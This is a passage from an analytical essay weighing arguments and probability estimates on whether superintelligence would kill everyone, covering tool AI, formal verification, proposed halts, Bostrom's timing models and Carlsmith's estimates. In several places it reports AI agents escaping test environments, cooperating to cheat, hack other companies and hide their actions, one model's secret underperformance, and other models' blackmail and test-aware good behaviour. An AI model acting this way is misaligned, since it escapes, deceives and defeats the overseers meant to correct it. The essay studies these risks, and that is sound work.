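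Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, was even more pessimistic about proof. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he imagined the Institute building what it believed was a Friendly AGI and having 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the formal argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai's comment that cryptographers, who have had decades to improve their methods, still often publish security proofs that turn out to contain mistakes or use the wrong definition of security. Karnofsky added that the AGI might have the right goal but a flawed picture of the world, and that the flaw might show up only after the AGI had changed a great deal. In his experience, complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

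Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure, but his objection uses the Institute's own premises. If a small error in an AI's values loses almost everything, a small error in the definition that a proof relies on does too. Anyone who accepts that small errors in values are this damaging should have little confidence in the proof.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky thought that what he called tool AI would be safer. Google Maps scores routes and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An AGI could likewise calculate which action would best achieve some aim and explain the result, leaving people to decide what to do. It would have no wishes of its own and no reason to trick anyone. It could also help people work out how to make other AIs safe, so most earlier work on Friendliness might become unnecessary. Muehlhauser seems to have disagreed, but he conceded that the Institute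 had not answered the point in clear writing.

Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is simple to say in English but not to program. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will supposedly cure cancer, people may be unable to check the claim and have to take it on faith. If the designers tell the AI to choose plans that people can understand, or reports that people will find accurate, it has to predict how readers will react and choose its words accordingly. It might then pick a gloomy forecast that comes true because the reader believes it. He also denied that most software works like Google Maps. A car's stability control acts without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds because waiting for a person would cost more than it was worth.

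Both men were partly right. The first popular chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools: they wrote answers, and people decided what to do with them. They were very useful and did not behave like maximisers. But companies soon gave the same kinds of model web browsers and access to computers, because customers wanted the work done, and the step from tool to agent was small. Karnofsky had considered that people might rush to build agents to gain power, and he argued that anyone that reckless would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness either. This was a good argument against the Institute's remedy, but it does not make the agents safe.

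### What proof can do in 2026

Proving properties of software takes much less work now than it did then. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. For comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, once took about 20 person-years.

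According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. They show that each program, given any input under 64 megabytes, finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. Ordinary tests can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

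Goertzel's objections explain why this worked for the libraries and would not work for a Friendly AI. The proofs assume a simplified model of a RISC-V chip running Linux, so a fault in a real chip could still cause a crash. That is his point about physics, and the risk is acceptable for most purposes. But "does not crash", unlike "friendly", has an exact meaning. It is also a very limited property, since a library for opening photographs would satisfy it even if it returned a blank picture every time.

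Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is specifying what the software should do and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but others agree. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique, but hearing that a system is formally verified still doesn't fill him with confidence, because such systems can have bugs. AI's great progress has therefore been in finding proofs, whereas Goertzel and Karnofsky worried mostly about what to prove.

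Proofs that are easy to produce could still make AI safer in a less ambitious way. Developers could prove that the software around an AI, such as the test environments from which agents escaped in 2026, has no memory errors for the AI to exploit. They wouldn't need to define friendliness to do this. But such a proof wouldn't stop an AI from persuading a member of staff to let it out.

### From proof to a halt

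In October 2013 MIRI was still trying to solve the problem. In a conversation about strategy that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said his next job was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Colleagues were organising workshops for mathematicians, and Paul Christiano was developing a probabilistic approach to the kind of self-reference that causes the Löb obstacle.

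In late 2020 MIRI announced that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By then the leading AIs were huge neural networks that nobody understood well enough to prove much about. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

Yudkowsky had already made the case for a halt in *Time* magazine in March 2023. Thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but he declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every advanced chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. He wrote that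 they should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent these runs.

The 2025 book goes further. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises its proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty of unlimited duration. The ban includes research because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given AI. If they cut it to a third every year, 1/243 of the chips would be enough after five years, so a limit on chips alone would soon fail. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore set the limit very low and require international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024.

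Bostrom adds that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition.

A halt avoids most of the objections to requiring proof of safety, since nobody has to define friendliness or predict what an AGI will do. But it needs far more cooperation. One careful team could in principle have carried out the 2013 plan, while a halt requires every country able to build superintelligence to take part or be forced to.

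### Partial measures

MacAskill thinks a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely and could do harm if governments carried it out badly. For example, if they stopped the leading companies for a few years, the others would catch up, and more competitors would be racing when development resumed. He also thinks the proposal draws attention away from many technical and political measures that people could adopt now.

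Several modest measures can add up. If five of them each removed a fifth of the remaining risk, about a third of the original risk would be left. An advocate of the strong claim would answer that a superintelligence that can defeat one of them can defeat the rest. That is plausible for an AI vastly more capable than its makers, but much less plausible for the slightly superhuman AI that MacAskill expects people to deal with first.

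But a halt may be more practical than MacAskill suggests. The most advanced chips come from very few factories, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A ban on research would be much harder to enforce, since a good idea for an algorithm can start on paper. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He argues that if AI improves gradually, people can see the danger in existing systems instead of having to imagine it. Gradual progress would thus make extinction less certain and a halt easier to agree on.

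### The cost of waiting

If advanced AI would have saved lives, delaying it would also lead to deaths. In 2010 one commenter told Goertzel that going ahead with an AGI without being 100% sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust". He replied that people who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries were killing his grandma. He also thought humans might need AGI's help to survive the other technologies they were developing.

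Bostrom's 2026 paper puts numbers on this argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone has the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, and so can expect about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, with probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

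(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's models of when to launch are more relevant. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. In these models everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which gives the right average lifespan. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 1 in 130 of the world's population a year, so the models overstate the immediate cost of a short delay by more than three times. (The difference shrinks over longer delays, as the people alive today get older.)

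The table gives the chance that a person alive today survives to benefit from superintelligence, assuming that a year of safety work removes a fifth of the risk.

| Risk now | Risk after a year | Launch now | Wait, with 1 in 40 dying first | Wait, with 1 in 130 dying first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 95% | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| 20% | 16% | 80% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| 90% | 72% | 10% | 27.3% | 27.8% |

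If the risk is 5%, whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the assumed death rate, but if the risk is 90%, waiting is clearly better whichever rate is assumed, provided that the year of waiting reduces the risk.

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and safety work is slow. In many of his scenarios, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the real system under controlled conditions. MIRI would reject this assumption, since it expects that an AI capable of taking over would hide its aims from the people studying it.

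His model of safety tests has a similar limit. A system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. If the risk stayed the same, they would pass five tests in a row 59% and 33% of the time, so five passes would do little to distinguish them. A system with a 95% risk would almost never pass all five. But the model assumes that dangerous systems fail more often, which is not true of one that behaves well because it knows it is being tested.

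Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online for discussion, he warned that the best date, all things considered, also depends on factors he had left out, including the weight given to all future generations. If they are given weight, extinction would be vastly worse than a delay, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

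Häggström read Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom was trying to serve, and he worries that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he reaches 65. "Accelerationism" fits Bostrom's advice for the years before AGI, which in many of his scenarios is to go faster than developers otherwise would, but not his advice to pause once AGI exists. Bostrom also warns that a badly carried out pause could do more harm than good.

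## How the commitments combine into near certainty

Bostrom's advice about when to launch superintelligence depends heavily on how likely it is to kill everyone. The modest view is that extinction is likely enough to justify serious action now, while the strong view is that it is close to certain if people build superintelligence without a special guarantee. Someone can find each step of the argument for extinction probable and still be far from the strong view, because all the steps have to be true.

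### Multiplying the premises

Not all eight commitments belong in the calculation. The remedy is a conclusion, and the fragility of value and hard takeoff are mainly reasons to believe other steps. Once somebody has built a superintelligence, the argument that everyone dies needs roughly five premises:

1. Its goals are seriously different from what its makers intended.
2. Those goals give it enough reason to take control of the world.
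3. Nobody notices and corrects the problem in time.
4. It can defeat everyone who resists, including other AIs.
5. Its victory leaves no survivors.

If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%.

| Probability of each premise, given the earlier ones | Probability that all five are true |
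|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% |

The combined probability cannot exceed that of the weakest premise. If the first four premises are each 99% likely and the last is 50% likely, the combined probability is 48%. Christiano's 2023 estimates gave most people about an even chance of surviving a takeover, so by those figures, everyone's death would be less likely than not even if a takeover were certain.

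### Carlsmith's estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on such an argument. It estimates the chance that power-seeking AIs will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It considers AIs that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy.

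| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AIs. | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AIs in use seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. | 65% | 14% |
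| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure came from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He gave the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without the need for AIs that plan. He found the third premise the hardest to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build an AI that would not seek power under any conditions, but developers may only need one that behaves well in the conditions it will actually meet.

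He thought people might use dangerous AIs even if they suspected a problem. He imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees that were much cleverer than humans and that invented vaccines and cancer cures in exchange for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, governments would find it very hard not to ask for their help. People would then rely on the chimpanzees for more and more, until the chimpanzees had a real chance to seize power.

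The strong claim is about what happens *if* somebody builds superintelligence, whereas Carlsmith's 5% also depends on his first two premises, which are about whether people will build advanced AI at all. The two are therefore not directly comparable. By late 2026 the leading companies were plainly trying to build it. If both premises are true, the other four give 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 10%. Those four would have to average about 97% to bring the total to 90%. Carlsmith's catastrophe also includes futures in which people survive but lose power, so his figure for extinction would be lower. But a superintelligence would be more dangerous than the weakest AIs he was considering.

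In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not say in the note which premises had changed. The new estimate is double the old one but still far from near certainty.

### Do staged estimates come out too low?

Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating the "multiple stage fallacy". In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which came to 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages is evidently stronger than he looked, and will probably survive the next one too.

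Carlsmith knew of this objection and agreed that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have turned out to be true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total. He replied that stating the argument in one or two steps can hide how many things it requires. He also rewrote it with three premises and again got about 5%, but this was not an independent check because he had tried to make his figures consistent.

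An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard, in which case each of the five premises is 95% likely, and an even chance that it is easy, in which case each is 40% likely. Someone who considers each premise separately will give each one 67.5% and get a total of 14%. The right answer is 39%, the average of the 77% chance that all five hold if alignment is hard and the 1% chance if it is easy. So Yudkowsky is right that staged estimates can be much too low. But 39% is not near certainty, and to get there people would already have to know that alignment is hard.

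Splitting the argument into premises can still produce a high estimate. Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report assigned their own probabilities to his premises, and their overall estimates differed because they disagreed about the premises. Soares's was at least 77%, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, was 65%. Tarsney's was 3.5%, and Thorstad's was 0.00002%.

### Does survival need many things to go right?

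Soares argued in a 2022 essay that, contrary to arguments like Carlsmith's, it is survival that requires a long list of successes. Researchers have to solve the technical problem, the organisation that builds the AI has to use the solution properly, and the rest of the world has to be in a state where a well-meaning AI can make things safe. If each has a 50% chance, humanity's chance of survival is 12.5%.

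Arithmetic cannot show whether people need every item on Soares's list to survive or whether any one of several things would save them. In the first case a single failure kills them, while in the second all of those things have to fail. Several possibilities could each be enough to save people. Training might give the AI decent goals, people might catch a weaker AI misbehaving, or an AI that takes over might care about humans a little. Soares thinks each of these is very unlikely, but he has to argue for that in each case, because the structure of his list is not evidence for it.

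His case is stronger on the number of developers. Carlsmith also worried that as more organisations become able to build dangerous AIs, at least one of them will be careless. If ten companies each have an independent 5% chance of releasing an AI that takes over, the chance that at least one does so is 40%, and extra care by a single company lowers it only slightly. A steady risk of 5% a year adds up to 64% over twenty years. But the total approaches certainty only if the danger continues for decades and people neither learn from it nor use safer AIs to protect themselves.

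Yudkowsky's confidence also rests partly on a prediction about what people will do. In a 2022 April Fools' Day post, which Kraus quotes, he wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

One reader of the 2025 book asked why Yudkowsky was so much more confident than other researchers who also knew of no workable plan. A defender replied that those researchers put too much hope in solutions nobody has thought of. A lottery ticket doesn't have a 50% chance of winning just because it will either win or lose. We know this because nearly all tickets lose, but nobody knows what share of the AIs that training might produce would kill everyone. The defender added that 99% confidence is not extreme, since people are surer than that of many things. The reader asked how many of those things someone as well informed as Christiano would think probably false. Disagreement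 among experts doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong, but anyone who is 99% sure needs a good explanation of why other experts disagree.

### Individual estimates

When a New York Times reporter first met Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him, as the reporter recounts in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Soares thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. His estimate also depends on how soon somebody builds superintelligence and whether governments stop it, so it does not mean that he has become less confident in the strong claim. He told his interviewer that he did not consider extinction inevitable.

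Soares compared his confidence to that of someone expecting to lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, one of the best players in history. But people can be sure of losing to Carlsen because he has a record of thousands of games, and there is no comparable record for a superintelligence.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was much less certain. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. If he thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving in that time, this would imply at least a 20% chance of extinction once it was built. Pinker cites Scott Alexander's range of one in five to one in three, which is well above MacAskill's 1% to 10%. However, MacAskill regards anything from 1% to 40% as compatible with his general strategy.

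METR's report on Anthropic made several people more worried in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that misalignment will disrupt ordinary life within a year at "maybe 20%" (quoted in wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). He included war and the release of biological weapons as well as death and enslavement, so his figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

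Faster AI progress is a good reason to raise an estimate of the risk of extinction in the next ten years. It is a weaker reason to raise the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone once built, though it has some bearing on that because people will have less time to prepare.

Some critics of the AI industry reject these warnings. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told a worried television presenter that he need not fear extinction within five years. Marcus believes that AI is already doing harm and carries many risks, but he calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd.

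An average of these figures would be misleading because the people who publish estimates are not a random sample. Carlsmith warned that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. Even so, most of the estimates fall well short of near certainty.

### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a wider group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median chance they gave of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, was 5%. Those asked only about such an outcome from losing control of AI gave a median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so neither figure seems carefully worked out.

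A smaller 2025 survey by Severin Field may explain part of the disagreement. Only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew least about AI safety tended to be the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament designed to get people with different views to persuade one another. Experts on various risks worked with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3% among the AI experts and 0.4% among the superforecasters, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

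In 2023 the Institute spent eight weeks on a follow-up with eleven worried forecasters and eleven sceptics. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups largely agreed about what would happen by 2030, but the sceptics expected powerful AI to take longer and thought a prediction as dramatic as extinction needed very good evidence. The worried group thought that building something cleverer than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

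The Institute also looked for events that might settle the dispute. The best candidate was a finding, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, even this would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap. The agents that escaped in 2026 met part of the description, and it would be useful to know how much the sceptics have changed their minds.

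Measured in odds, Yudkowsky is further from the worried forecasters than they are from the sceptics. Moving from the sceptics' 0.12% to the worried forecasters' 20% takes evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 200, while moving from 20% to Yudkowsky's 99.5% takes evidence that multiplies them by about 800. The comparison is rough because the forecasters allowed for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by 2100.

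In 2025 the Institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of risk less, particularly if those estimates relied on powerful AI being far away. But the Institute found no clear relation between how accurate people's short-term predictions were and how worried they were about extinction.

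### Can anyone test the claim in advance?

If everyone dies, nobody will be left to confirm the prediction of extinction, so evidence for it has to come from what the theory implies about weaker AIs. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the company Mechanize to automate work with AI, argued in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies too little about weaker AIs. They asked only for falsifiable predictions about present systems and did not demand to see a hostile superintelligence.

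Barnett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, and many possible motives for sharing food are not generous, but nobody should believe in a plot without evidence of one. They think we should judge AIs that act friendly the same way. However, we trust our coworkers because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison one another. We know much less about AIs, and companies have trained them to seem friendly.

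In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or drove users to delusions, and they treat this behaviour as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of it is distinctly human. For example, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a human dictator. This is a fair objection to calling the drives "alien", but it is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligence with the character of a human dictator would also be extremely dangerous. Such a character would make extinction somewhat less likely, since even dictators usually want some people around.

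Yudkowsky explained in a 2007 essay that if seeing something would make you more confident in a theory, failing to see it has to make you less confident. Suppose his theory gave a 90% chance that leading models would misbehave seriously by now, and a rival theory gave 60%. Seeing the misbehaviour multiplies the odds in favour of his theory over the rival by 1.5, and not seeing it would have divided them by four. Advocates of the strong claim can therefore count GPT-6 Astra's secret underperformance as evidence for their theory, but they also have to count good behaviour as evidence against it in situations where it predicts trouble.

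On 16 September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares published *One Year Closer*, a review of the year written with Duncan Sabien. They describe how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, became very active on the internet in June and hacked other companies in July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. The agents also debated, chose leaders, pressured one another and investigated their own mortality. Gioino adds that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that in many cases they tried to hide what they had done.

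This is much better evidence than Vaid's experiment was that AIs can cooperate against their developers' wishes. It also counts against the view that such behaviour is only a story. But it fits the modest versions of the commitments about as well as the strong ones. As far as anyone knows, the agents did no lasting harm, and the review does not describe a plan to get rid of humans. Soares said the incident gave him hope because it showed the public parts of his argument.

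Predictions with dates allow a partial test. If people are still alive in late 2036, anyone comparing Soares with a forecaster who had put survival at 99% should roughly double the odds they give the forecaster, unless a halt to AI development explains their survival. Researchers could run better tests sooner by measuring whether serious hidden misbehaviour becomes more or less common as models become more capable, and whether good behaviour lasts when a model believes it could get away with a takeover. The strong claim would be much easier to judge if its advocates wrote down beforehand what results they expected.

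### Do the policies need near certainty?

After MacAskill criticised the 2025 book, Bensinger accused him of more or less telling governments to sit back and let superintelligence happen. Shlegeris objected that this was a ridiculous straw man, since MacAskill had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident about what MacAskill believed, but thought MacAskill had been cagey.

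Bensinger then wrote that the two sides seemed to agree that a slowdown would be good in principle, that the AI companies are wildly irresponsible, that governments should get very involved, that somebody should monitor computing power, and that the world might want a halt at some point. He added that these points mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20% to 50% or worse. MacAskill agreed with much of the list, but he wanted the *option* to slow down later and leaned towards thinking that faster progress at that time was mildly good.

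Shlegeris accepted that the weaker claims matter most for decisions. But the book emphasised the much stronger claim that superintelligence is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and he thought the book didn't justify it. He therefore considered it reasonable for MacAskill to respond to that claim.

The weaker claims still justify a good deal of caution. In Bostrom's model, a 20% risk was enough to justify a year of safety work before launch. Christiano called for a pause without saying that extinction was nearly certain.

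The claim that extinction is nearly certain is mainly an argument against settling for partial measures instead of a halt. If the risk is 20% and ordinary precautions would halve it, those precautions are extremely valuable. If the risk is 99% and a superintelligence would defeat nearly all such precautions, they might reduce it only to 98%, and a halt would be almost the only thing worth working for.

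Another advantage of the strong claim is its clarity. wennerberg complains that Hubinger mentioned human extinction as if it were a fun fact, and that Shlegeris surrounded his warning with dry qualifications. Protesters whose posters say that AI will kill us all are at least easy to understand. But when wennerberg asked at a book talk why these protesters and campaigners against data centres seemed so disconnected, the audience laughed.

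MacAskill worries that people who hear only the strong claim will give up, because they think a ban lasting decades will never happen. He described a conversation with a potential donor who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled the world's philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was a big part of the reason.
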